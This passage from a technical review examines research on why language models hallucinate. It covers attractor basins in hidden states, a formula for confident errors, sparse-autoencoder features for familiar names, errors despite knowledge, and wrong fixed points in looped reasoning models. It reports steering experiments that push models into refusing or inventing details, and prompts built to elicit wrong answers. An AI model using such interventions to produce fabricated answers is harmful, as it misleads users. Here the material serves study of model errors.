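An appendix reports a much lower rate of capture, 9 of 100. In one example, a question about E002050 started toward the centroid of E001050, which has a similar name. Even the captured states were about 120 from the nearest centroid, compared with 134 for the rest and 22 for real recall. Liang and colleagues note that this measurement comes before the first digit and suggest that the digits then draw the state closer to the basin. That could explain why the two counts differ.

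But if the written digits pull the state toward the centroid, the attraction may depend on the text. The model had memorised 1,586 different codes, and there are 900 possible three-digit beginnings, so a random beginning has about an 83% chance of matching at least one stored code. After the model writes three invented digits, its input will often contain the start of a real code, and a tendency to complete memorised codes could produce the attraction. To distinguish this from a basin in the hidden states, an experimenter could force the model to write digits that match no stored code and check whether the state still approaches the same centroid.

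The invented codes give mixed evidence. When one matched a stored code, that code belonged to the entity with the nearest centroid about 16% of the time. Picking one of the 1,600 entities at random would give 0.06%, so the position of the state does seem to matter in some cases. But capture should produce the nearest entity's code, and in the other 84% of matches the model wrote a different entity's code. Liang and colleagues attribute these matches to a general bias in the output toward codes the model trained on.

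The bias can be strong. With the single-wording MLP adapter, 26.5% of answers about unlearned entities exactly matched a stored code, while about 1.8% of random five-digit numbers would. With the largest adapter on all the matrices, the share was 80.5%. In the published examples, the MLP adapter gave 95991 for both E002003 and E002004. An attractor would make different questions end in the same answer, but so would a readout that favours certain digits regardless of the hidden state.

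### A formula for confident errors

Liang and colleagues also propose a law for how often wrong answers are confident. They count an answer as confident if its output entropy is below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits). The law depends on the logit gap, Δ, the difference between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens. If there were only two tokens, a logit gap of 5 would give them probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, they found that entropy usually falls below 0.1 nats once Δ is above about 5.

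They then assume that the logit gaps of wrong answers follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the mean is Δ̄, the share of wrong answers above a cutoff c is

C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

The fitted value of c is about 5.9. With a mean logit gap of 3, C is exp(−1.97), or 14%. With a mean of 10, it is exp(−0.59), or 55%. So if training keeps widening the logit gaps, a growing share of the remaining errors will be confident.

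The formula fits 21 combinations of model and question set with an r² of 0.88. The 12 models were instruction-tuned, had 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, and were tested on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The other three combinations had almost no confident errors. The largest mean logit gap was 4.02, so a mean of 10 is well outside the tested range. At 4.02, the formula gives 23%, and the measured share was about 28%.

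The good fit isn't evidence about basins, because the formula contains no hidden states. C and Δ̄ both come from the output scores on the same wrong answers, so the fit mainly shows that logit gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution. A statistical test rejected an exact exponential distribution for two of the three models that the researchers examined more closely.

Multiplying C by the overall error rate gives the share of all questions that a model answers confidently and wrongly. Liang and colleagues call these errors undetectable and report that the share rises from under 0.5% in models below 1 billion parameters to about 18% at 14 billion. The table gives this share, calculated from their results, for the two largest families.

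| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| Falcon3 1B | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3 3B | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Falcon3 10B | 2.5% | 7.0% |

The share generally rises with model size, but the 18% comes from one model on one question set, and the same model is at 7% on TriviaQA. Falcon3 7B has fewer confident errors on NQ-Open than the 3B version, and the Qwen models barely change between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

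An entropy below 0.1 means that the top token has a probability of at least about 98%. If such probabilities were accurate, no more than about 2% of confident answers would be wrong, so 18% of *all* questions is a high rate of confident errors. One possible reason is that the entropy may be measured at the first generated token. An answer that opens with a stock word such as "The" would then count as confident before the model had named anything.

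"Undetectable" also means only undetectable by entropy. On confident errors, linear probes on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.54 for entropy. Liang and colleagues conclude that about 25% of these errors leave no internal signal, but AUROC doesn't measure the share of errors that leave a signal.

They expect margin to become more useful as models grow. The direct evidence is a toy experiment in which a two-layer network learned 500 associations. As the network became 16 times wider, the ratio of the unlearned items' margin to the learned items' margin grew from 1.2 to 153, and the share of confident errors rose from 52% to 99%. However, the network's accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, which makes it a poor model of large language models, since they generally recall more facts as they grow.

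### Features for familiar names

A different explanation starts from whether the model treats a name as familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any given state. Each direction d is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

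The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other at the last token of the name, and kept those that separated the groups for all four types. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

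These features affect whether the chat version of the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states, the 2-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model from writing in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

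Part of the mechanism involves certain later attention heads that normally collect facts from the position of the entity's name. They attend to it less when the name is unfamiliar, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even for famous names. This can explain, without reference to attractors, how a model ends up with no fact to report.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Anthropic's 2024 chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for known entities suppress that group. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, they suppress it strongly and the model answers "Basketball". For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, they don't suppress it and the model declines. When the researchers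 activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

A familiar name can also keep the model from refusing when it has no answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused.

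The Karpathy example shows a weakness in the test with random codes. Each entity in that test has only one attribute, so the model has a stored answer for every familiar name. An experimenter could ask the model for E000836's colour, which it never learned. If margin measures stored knowledge, the hidden state should be about as far from E000836's centroid as it is for an unlearned entity. If margin measures familiarity, the state should be closer, and the detector could classify an invented colour as a recalled fact.

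The recognition account also has gaps. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as a typical hidden state. Pushes this large can't show whether a small change would have faded, so the experiments neither support nor rule out basins.

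Recognising an entity is also different from predicting whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differed between correct and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about undisclosed or unknown information.

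Both accounts could be right. A missing basin would explain why the model has no true answer, and the recognition features would explain why it answers anyway instead of declining. The recognition account has more direct support, because changing the features changed what the model did. The codes experiment may be weak evidence about refusal, because the adapter was trained almost entirely on examples in which the model had to reply with a code.

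### Features that appear when the input makes no sense

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, propose that a transformer fills gaps in its input with familiar concepts. They first fed an image model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. Many of the features responded to recognisable subjects in real photographs, and adding some of them to the hidden states changed how the model labelled unrelated pictures. The model therefore uses some of the same internal directions for noise as for real objects.

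For text, Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of the input to Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. When they shuffled single words, an average of 81 more features became active at layer 9 than for normal text. Moving longer runs of words intact had a smaller effect. The researchers interpret these results as the model imposing structure on inputs that lack it.

The sparse autoencoder could produce some of this increase by itself. It learned to describe the hidden states of ordinary text with few features, and an unusual state may need more. Suppose its features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ordinary states lie along (1, 1). The state (1, 1) needs one feature, but (1, 0.5) needs two. The second feature is needed because the state matches the autoencoder's features poorly, not because the model has added a concept.

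The count also can't show whether the extra features lead to a common state. Cherukuri and Varshney's theory of collapse predicts that confusing inputs lead to similar hidden states, so unrelated shuffled texts should activate many of the same features. If the model were filling in different content each time, the features should vary from text to text. Comparing which features appear would help distinguish these possibilities.

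Suresh and colleagues then tested the link with hallucination by having Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles. An automatic judge scored each summary from 0 for faithful to 1 for hallucinated. The features active at layer 11 while the model read the article accounted for about 27% of the variation in those scores. They were also 73% accurate at predicting whether a summary would score above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing. Features at layer 18, the last layer, didn't predict the scores better than chance.

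When the researchers set the ten most predictive of the 16,384 features at layer 11 to zero, the average score of the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that the features help cause the errors. But the researchers had picked those 252 summaries for their high scores, so almost any disturbance that changed the summaries would tend to lower the average. Zeroing ten randomly chosen features in the same way would show how much of the drop is specific to the predictive ones.

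Summarizing an article also differs from answering a question about an entity the model never learned about, because the article supplies the facts. A false detail in a summary therefore doesn't show what a model does when it never had the information.

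## When a model errs on something it knows, does its internal state look different?

The evidence so far suggests that a model's internal state looks only slightly different when it errs on something it knows. When Llama 3 8B gives a wrong answer by drawing on what it has stored about a person, its hidden states look much like those behind a correct answer, and the best detector in the main study has an AUROC of only 0.69. When the model has little stored about the person, the same detector scores 0.93. Models also make confident errors on questions that they answer correctly in other wordings. However, being able to answer a question isn't quite the same as knowing a fact, and the studies differ in which they test.

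### How to tell whether a model knows something

A model can make an error from ignorance, because it never stored the fact, or an error despite knowledge, where the fact is in its weights but it writes something else. Researchers can't look up a fact in the weights, so they infer whether it is there from the model's answers.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, counted a trivia question as known if all six of the model's answers exactly matched the reference answer. The model produced one answer by always choosing the most likely token and five by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 66.0% of TriviaQA questions and wrong all six times on 30.6%.

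A model that answers a question wrong six times may still have some access to the right answer. The Mistral model that answered "Caerleon" 29 times gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once, and at that rate five random samples would miss it about 84% of the time. A model can also be right six times without knowing the answer, because it can repeat a good guess. One question in *HACK* asks which ocean contains the Java Trench. There are few oceans to choose from, and a model that merely associates Java with the Indian Ocean could be right every time.

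*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* then keeps the question and changes the text around it. One prompt begins with a child asking for help with a school project. Another contains deliberate misspellings and describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass. If the model now gets a known question wrong, the researchers count it as an error despite knowledge.

But the Alice and Bob prompt describes Bob as the weaker student and encourages guessing, so a model that answers wrongly may be writing a plausible continuation rather than making a mistake. *HACK* added prompts that avoid this problem, including some that resemble ordinary users' requests. The table gives the share of known questions that each model then got wrong.

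| Model | TriviaQA, ordinary requests | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, ordinary requests | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Role-play therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the errors at most. Even an instruction to be truthful and accurate could produce one. With such an instruction, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. (The altered prompts also contained one worked example instead of the three in the knowledge test, which may account for some of the errors.)

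Simhi and colleagues then used steering to check whether they had sorted the errors correctly. They shifted the activations of 48 attention heads by the average difference between activations for correct and false answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only when the right answer is already stored. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those made from ignorance.

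This supports the division, but part of the gap could have a simpler explanation. If the right answer ranks first under one wording, it probably ranks a close second under another, so almost any disturbance might move it back to first. Steering in random directions would show how much the particular direction matters.

### Certain and wrong

To find confident errors among these, Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those that mean the same thing, and measured how widely the probability spread over the groups.

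They set each cutoff for "certain" at the value that best separated correct answers from an equal number of false ones. For Mistral with the child's prompt, the cutoff was a first-token probability of 0.5. Liang and colleagues used a much stricter limit for confident errors, an output entropy of about 0.14 bits. When the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is at least 1 bit.

Between 10% and 40% of errors on known questions passed the cutoff, and the follow-up found 9% to 43%. Such confident errors occurred on a much smaller share of all known questions. For Mistral with ordinary requests, multiplying the follow-up's rates gives about 0.9% on TriviaQA and 3.6% on Natural Questions. Instruction tuning made the errors more confident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's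 errors reached at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's errors were about as certain as the 9B version's, or slightly more so.

Finding some errors above the cutoff isn't evidence that they are a separate kind of error. If the certainty scores of correct answers and errors followed two bell curves with centres two units apart and standard deviations of one unit, the best cutoff would still leave 16% of the errors on the certain side.

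Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced such an error under either prompt did so under both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap was smaller when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, falling to 7% for Llama on Natural Questions, compared with 3% for random sets.

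So certainty depends partly on the question, not just the prompt. But uncertainty may also depend partly on the question, since one with many plausible answers could keep the model uncertain under both prompts. The researchers could test this by checking whether the least certain errors recur as often as the most certain ones.

Errors on things a model knows may also be rare in other settings. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), changing a fact that an answer had committed to reduced the share of answers with an error from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, only 1 of 111 errors both disappeared after the change and involved something the model got right when tested separately. In the older snowballing experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of their own false claims, so the share of errors on things a model knows probably depends heavily on the choice of questions.

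### Errors that draw on the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides errors by whether the answer relies on what the model has stored about the subject. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is probably using a real association, because his name and the city's often appear together. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it is probably guessing.

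Researchers put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama answered 3,506 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

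Associated errors were more common for famous people. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones. For the least viewed, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Cheang and colleagues then corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, one layer at a time. The interventions that strongly affected correct answers also strongly affected associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors. Blocking attention gave the same pattern, which the researchers acknowledge was expected because they had used it to label the errors. They treat the two corruption tests as independent evidence, which is only partly right because corrupting the name's hidden states removes the same information before attention can carry it forward.

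The hidden states showed the same division. In the early layers, the last-token states within each group had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, this had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

The unassociated errors therefore cluster together while correct answers spread out, much as Cherukuri and Varshney's theory of a default state predicts. But the states of these errors began close together and moved apart, though less than in the other groups. A cluster can form without any attraction if the prompt's shared wording still dominates the states, and Cheang and colleagues suggest that this happened here because the name contributed little.

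They also trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC on Llama.

| Information used by the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

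On Mistral, the last-token detector scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. A detector that uses only page views reaches 0.87 on unassociated errors, so the high score there mostly reflects how obscure the person is.

The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering those it had gotten right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the first kind. It refused only 28% of questions with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions with associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

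Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Their labeling method may exaggerate this. Blocking the subject may change little when the model spreads its probability over many common names, because those names would be likely anyway, but it will usually change the output a lot when nearly all the probability is on one name. The method may therefore select confident errors, making the selected errors look more like correct answers. Comparing them with correct answers of similar output entropy would show how much of the similarity remains.

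Associated errors also aren't necessarily errors despite knowledge. The experiment doesn't test whether the model ever gives the right parent or birth date, so some of these errors may be about facts the model never learned, even though the person is familiar. Asking for such a fact is much like asking the model from the codes experiment for E000836's colour. Asking each question six times, as Simhi and colleagues did, would at least roughly separate these errors from errors despite knowledge.

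### Wrong answers supplied by the experimenter

MLOps Community's May 2026 blog post, *Hallucinations in LLMs Are Not a Bug in the Data*, makes the much stronger claim that when a model gives a confident wrong answer, it has encoded the right one and then moved away from it. The post calls this an override. It doesn't name its source, but its figures match those in Marín's *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026).

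In that study, Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and supplied a right and a wrong answer to each, so the models didn't make the errors themselves. Each answer was one token long. One question asks whether a retired 68-year-old client should choose high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Marín appended each answer separately to its question and compared the resulting hidden state with the state for the question alone. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the right and wrong answers moved the state about equally far but in different directions, as any two different words might.

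The evidence for an override comes from applying the model's readout to its intermediate layers and calculating

κ = p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong)]

A κ of 0.5 means that the readout gives the right and wrong tokens equal probability. In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, κ fell as low as 0.08 after the wrong answer, where the wrong token had about 11.5 times the probability of the right one.

However, when Marín appended the right token, the readout favoured that token too. In Gemma 2 2B, κ at the last layer was 0.93 after the right answer and 0.08 after the wrong one, so the appended token received 93% of the combined probability in the first case and 92% in the second. This looks more like the model carrying forward whatever word it was given than suppressing a fact.

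Marín's revised version, from July 2026, is much more cautious than the blog post. In it, Marín states that the results can't distinguish rejecting the wrong answer from conforming to it, and proposes appending an unrelated word as a control. Marín makes no claim there about errors in freely generated text.

The patching results are questionable too. Marín replaced hidden states from wrong-answer runs with those from right-answer runs, one layer at a time. No layer consistently restored the right token in Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B. But the two runs differ only in their last token, so if the replacement works as described, it should fully restore the right token at every layer. For the same reason, the layer shouldn't have mattered immediately after Akarlar's swaps.

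A third model, StableLM 2 1.6B, did show roughly complete recovery at every layer, but Marín excluded it as an artefact. Some of its scores exceeded complete recovery, so the code for this model may also be faulty. But the missing effect in the other two models looks more like a failed replacement than evidence that the computation is spread across many layers. The study therefore can't establish whether a model's own confident errors involve an override.

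### One process for true and false answers

The strongest argument against a separate regime for errors is that whether an answer is true depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a model's training text ended while Yangon was still Myanmar's capital. Asked for the capital, the model correctly answers "Yangon". If the government then moves the capital, the unchanged model processes the same prompt through the same hidden states and gives the same answer, which is now false. A detector that reads only hidden states has to give both answers the same score.

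The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in a comment that Willison (2023) republished, saying that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do". On this view, the model always continues text from an imperfect memory of its training data, and people call the result a hallucination when it is false. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors fit this description well, because the link between Obama and Chicago helps the model answer correctly about where he studied but can also lead it to answer incorrectly about where he was born.

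*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of errors that also requires no special process. A model that wrote only true statements could be used as a classifier, by labelling a statement true if the model was likely to write it. If the available evidence doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, no classifier can label them reliably, so a model that keeps answering will sometimes be wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derives a lower bound on the rate of such errors that holds even under ideal conditions.

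The share of facts that appear only once in the training text suggests how large the rate could be. Suppose that 20 of every 100 birthday mentions in that text are of a birthday that appears only once. Good–Turing, a standard statistical estimate, then implies that about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be of birthdays that are not in the training text. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so the model can only guess these.

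Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way researchers score models encourages guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the expected score. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They propose changing the scoring of the main existing benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

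These arguments don't establish whether a model's internal state looks different when it errs. Two models could have the same output probabilities, and so the same error rate, but quite different hidden states. The incentive to guess could explain why a model answers when it has stored little about a name, but it doesn't explain a confident error on a question the model usually gets right. The Yangon example shows that detectors can't catch every false answer, but they could still be useful, because most errors don't arise from changes in the world after training.

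### What a shared process can leave behind

A single process can produce true and false answers that differ measurably. Suppose a model always chooses the name most strongly associated with the question, and the chosen name leads the runner-up by an average of 3 points when the model is right and 2 points when it is wrong. If each group has a standard deviation of one point, a detector that uses only the size of the lead has an AUROC of 0.76. This detector wouldn't be evidence of a separate regime, because the same process produces both kinds of answer and they differ only in degree.

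Clusters of internal states can overlap heavily and still differ in a way a detector can read. Cheang and colleagues measured overlap with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for heavily overlapping ones. On Llama, it was 0.397 between unassociated errors and correct answers but only 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers. The coefficient uses distances over all dimensions, so it can be near 0 even when two groups differ clearly along one direction. Suppose two groups have a standard deviation of one unit in each of 1,000 dimensions and their centroids are 4 units apart. Their silhouette is only about 0.004, but a detector that measures position along the line between the centroids has an AUROC of 0.998.

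The trained detectors are therefore better evidence, and they find a difference. On associated errors, the 95% interval for Cheang and colleagues' last-token detector is 0.66 to 0.72, clearly above chance. Probing a different position might reveal more, as Orgad and colleagues found when they probed the last token of the exact answer.

*HACK* provides some evidence about errors that models make despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish these errors from correct answers, using the hidden state of the final answer token at layer 15. Probes trained with one kind of prompt scored within 5% of those trained with the prompt used for testing, which suggests that the signal isn't tied to one wording. However, different prompts often caused errors on the same questions, with overlaps of 29% to 47%. If some questions appeared in both the training and test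 data, the probes could have detected the questions or their answers rather than a sign of error.

A stricter test would put all the prompts for a question in either the training set or the test set. It would also match correct and false answers on output entropy, so that the probe couldn't succeed by measuring confidence. A mixing test suited to Akarlar's runs could then look for a difference in kind by taking a question that the model answers correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, mixing the two hidden states, and checking whether the mixtures move toward one of two separate groups in the later layers.

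## Do wrong chains of reasoning become trapped?

Some wrong chains of reasoning do become trapped, at least in small models that apply the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state. In such a model, a wrong answer can be an attractor in the textbook sense, and computer-assisted proofs have shown this in individual cases. In other runs, the state stays near an almost correct answer for a while and then moves away. There is much less evidence for models that write out their reasoning. A tiny push can change what they write, but studies so far haven't tested whether a chain that has gone wrong returns to the same error after a push.

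### Written steps and repeated layers

Most language models reason by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. A looped model (also called a recurrent-depth model) passes its hidden state through the same block of layers many times before it answers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that a written chain fills more of the context as it grows, while extra loops add no text.

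One loop has the form

z → F(z, x)

where z is the hidden state, x is the encoded problem and F is the block of layers. Neither F nor x changes from loop to loop, so the hidden state can have a true fixed point, which the changing layers of an ordinary transformer rule out. The input text also stays the same throughout, so any attraction must come from the hidden state.

Some researchers design models around this property. *Equilibrium Reasoners* starts from the hypothesis that a looped model generalises by learning stable fixed points that correspond to valid solutions. The model may also learn stable states whose readout gives a wrong solution, which *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls spurious fixed points.

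### Settling on the wrong grid

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked for such points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped model that solves 55.0% of the very hard Sudoku puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme set. They decoded the hidden state into a grid after each loop and measured its error. The error fell smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it fell quickly to a fairly low level and stayed there for many loops. It then either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it.

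The paths of the hidden states showed the same thing. Some runs reached the solution within a few loops, and others jumped to it after staying near one state for a long time. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated, and others settled at a state whose grid was wrong.

For one puzzle that the model solved after lingering, Ren and Liu started the hidden state at many points on a plane and recorded where it went. States that began nearer the correct resting place reached it in one or two loops. States that began nearer the wrong one moved toward it and stayed there for a large and varying number of loops, sometimes until the run ended. A clear line separated the two regions. This pattern is close to what the two-basin map from the opening section would produce, and it is much more direct evidence than any AUROC.

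It still doesn't quite establish a wrong attractor. The model follows a fixed rule with no randomness, so if a state near the wrong resting place eventually leaves without being disturbed, that place didn't attract it in the strict sense.

The correct answer isn't always a fixed point either. When Ren and Liu gave the model very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell missing, it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. It sometimes solved the puzzle and then changed the right grid to a wrong one. They attribute this to training only on hard puzzles, and adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem. So even when the architecture allows a right answer to attract nearby states, whether it does depends on the training data.

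### Trapped or only delayed

A second number added to the two-basin map shows how a delay can look like a trap. Let g halve at every step while h follows the old rule:

g → g/2

h → h + 0.5(h − h³)

If the state starts at g = 1 and h = 0.000001, then after ten updates g is 0.001 and h is 0.00006. The state seems to have settled at the origin, but h is growing by half at each step and reaches 0.99 by the 36th update. The origin is a saddle point, which means that states approach it along one direction and move away from it along another. An experimenter who stopped after 16 updates would have reported a fixed point that the state couldn't leave.

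Running the model for longer helps, but no finite run can prove that a state will never change. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives proofs for tiny models, which have 8 or 16 numbers for each of the 16 cells in a 4×4 Sudoku. To find wrong answers, the paper ran each model for 512 updates and collected states that had almost stopped changing. It then gives 51 computer-assisted proofs that a wrong attracting fixed point exists and disappears as the input gradually changes.

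The two-basin map can show how an attractor disappears. Add a constant c, which plays the part of the input:

h → h + 0.5(h − h³) + c

With c = 0, the attractors are at −1 and 1 and the boundary is at 0. With c = 0.1, the lower attractor moves up to −0.88 and the boundary moves down to −0.21. They meet at about −0.58 when c reaches 0.192, and at larger c neither exists. With c = 0.25, a state that starts at −1 passes zero on the tenth update and continues to the upper attractor.

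These proofs show that wrong attractors exist in trained looped models. They cover only selected cases in very small networks, so they don't indicate how common such attractors are. Removing a wrong attractor doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the state can move to another place that decodes to the same wrong grid.

### More attempts, better answers

Ren and Liu also tried to help the Hierarchical Reasoning Model avoid its wrong fixed points. Pushing the hidden state in arbitrary directions usually disrupted the computation, although it sometimes led the model to solve a puzzle it had failed. They therefore changed the input or the weights. Renaming the digits (writing every 3 as a 7, for example) gives an equivalent puzzle that the model processes differently. They made nine renamed copies of each puzzle, ran ten versions of the model saved at different points in training, and took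 a majority vote among the runs that had halted. The table gives the share of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions of the model | 64.2% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and renamed digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu conclude that the model guesses, in that it settles into the first fixed point it reaches, and more attempts give it more chances to reach the right one. The gains fit that account, but voting would help any model whose mistakes vary between attempts, whether or not it has basins. The map of starting states is better evidence for their account. Later methods apply the same idea by adding noise inside the loop, and *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes several that do this to explore alternative solutions.

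### Why nearby starts can take very different times

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the delays in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They argue that looped models show transient chaos, in which nearby states separate in a complicated way for a while and then all reach the same resting place.

A rule for numbers between 0 and 1 shows how this can happen. If the number is below a half, the rule triples it. Otherwise, the rule subtracts it from 1 and triples the result. This repeats until the result exceeds 1. The rule stops after one step from 0.4, five steps from 0.301 and 14 steps from 0.300001. It never stops from exactly 0.3, because the number alternates between 0.3 and 0.9.

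Every run that starts in the middle third stops after one step. Runs that start in the middle third of each remaining piece stop after two steps, those that start in the middle third of each piece then left stop after three, and so on. A map of stopping times therefore has the same structure at every scale, which makes it a fractal. Almost every run ends the same way, so the fractal shows only how many steps each run takes.

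Lai and colleagues drew such maps for four looped models. Three were Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models on mazes, and the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The fourth was Parcae, a 140-million-parameter looped language model that they trained further on Countdown, an arithmetic game. For each problem, they picked two random directions in the space of hidden states, laid a 200-by-200 grid of starting points over the plane they define, and counted the loops from each point until the decoded answer stopped changing. The maps were smooth for easy problems, but regions of fast and slow convergence were finely interleaved for hard ones.

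Their "basin" is therefore a set of starts that share a settling time rather than a destination. They also exclude from their statistics any map in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final solution. That makes sense for measuring delay, but it removes the cases in which several attractors compete. Despite the word "trap" in the title, we can't learn from the study how often a run stays stuck on a wrong answer permanently.

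To measure complexity, Lai and colleagues divided each map into small boxes, computed the entropy of the settling times inside each box and averaged the results. This basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops a problem needed. Part of that relationship may be automatic, because a map with longer settling times can have higher entropy even if it isn't a fractal. If every start in a box settles after one or two loops, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, whereas 20 possible settling times allow up to 3.0.

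Their uncertainty exponent, α, is a more specific test. It describes how the fraction f of nearby pairs with different settling times shrinks with their separation ε:

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so placing the two points in each pair ten times closer together makes them ten times less likely to differ. In the tripling rule, α is about 0.37, and the same change makes them only about 2.3 times less likely to differ. Lai and colleagues report that α and basin entropy are strongly correlated. Under magnification, only some of the models produced true fractals. In the others, the pattern became simpler at finer scales, as it does for a pendulum that loses energy to friction. For those models, the claim that even an infinitesimal change to the start can greatly lengthen a run is too strong.

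### Almost correct answers as saddles

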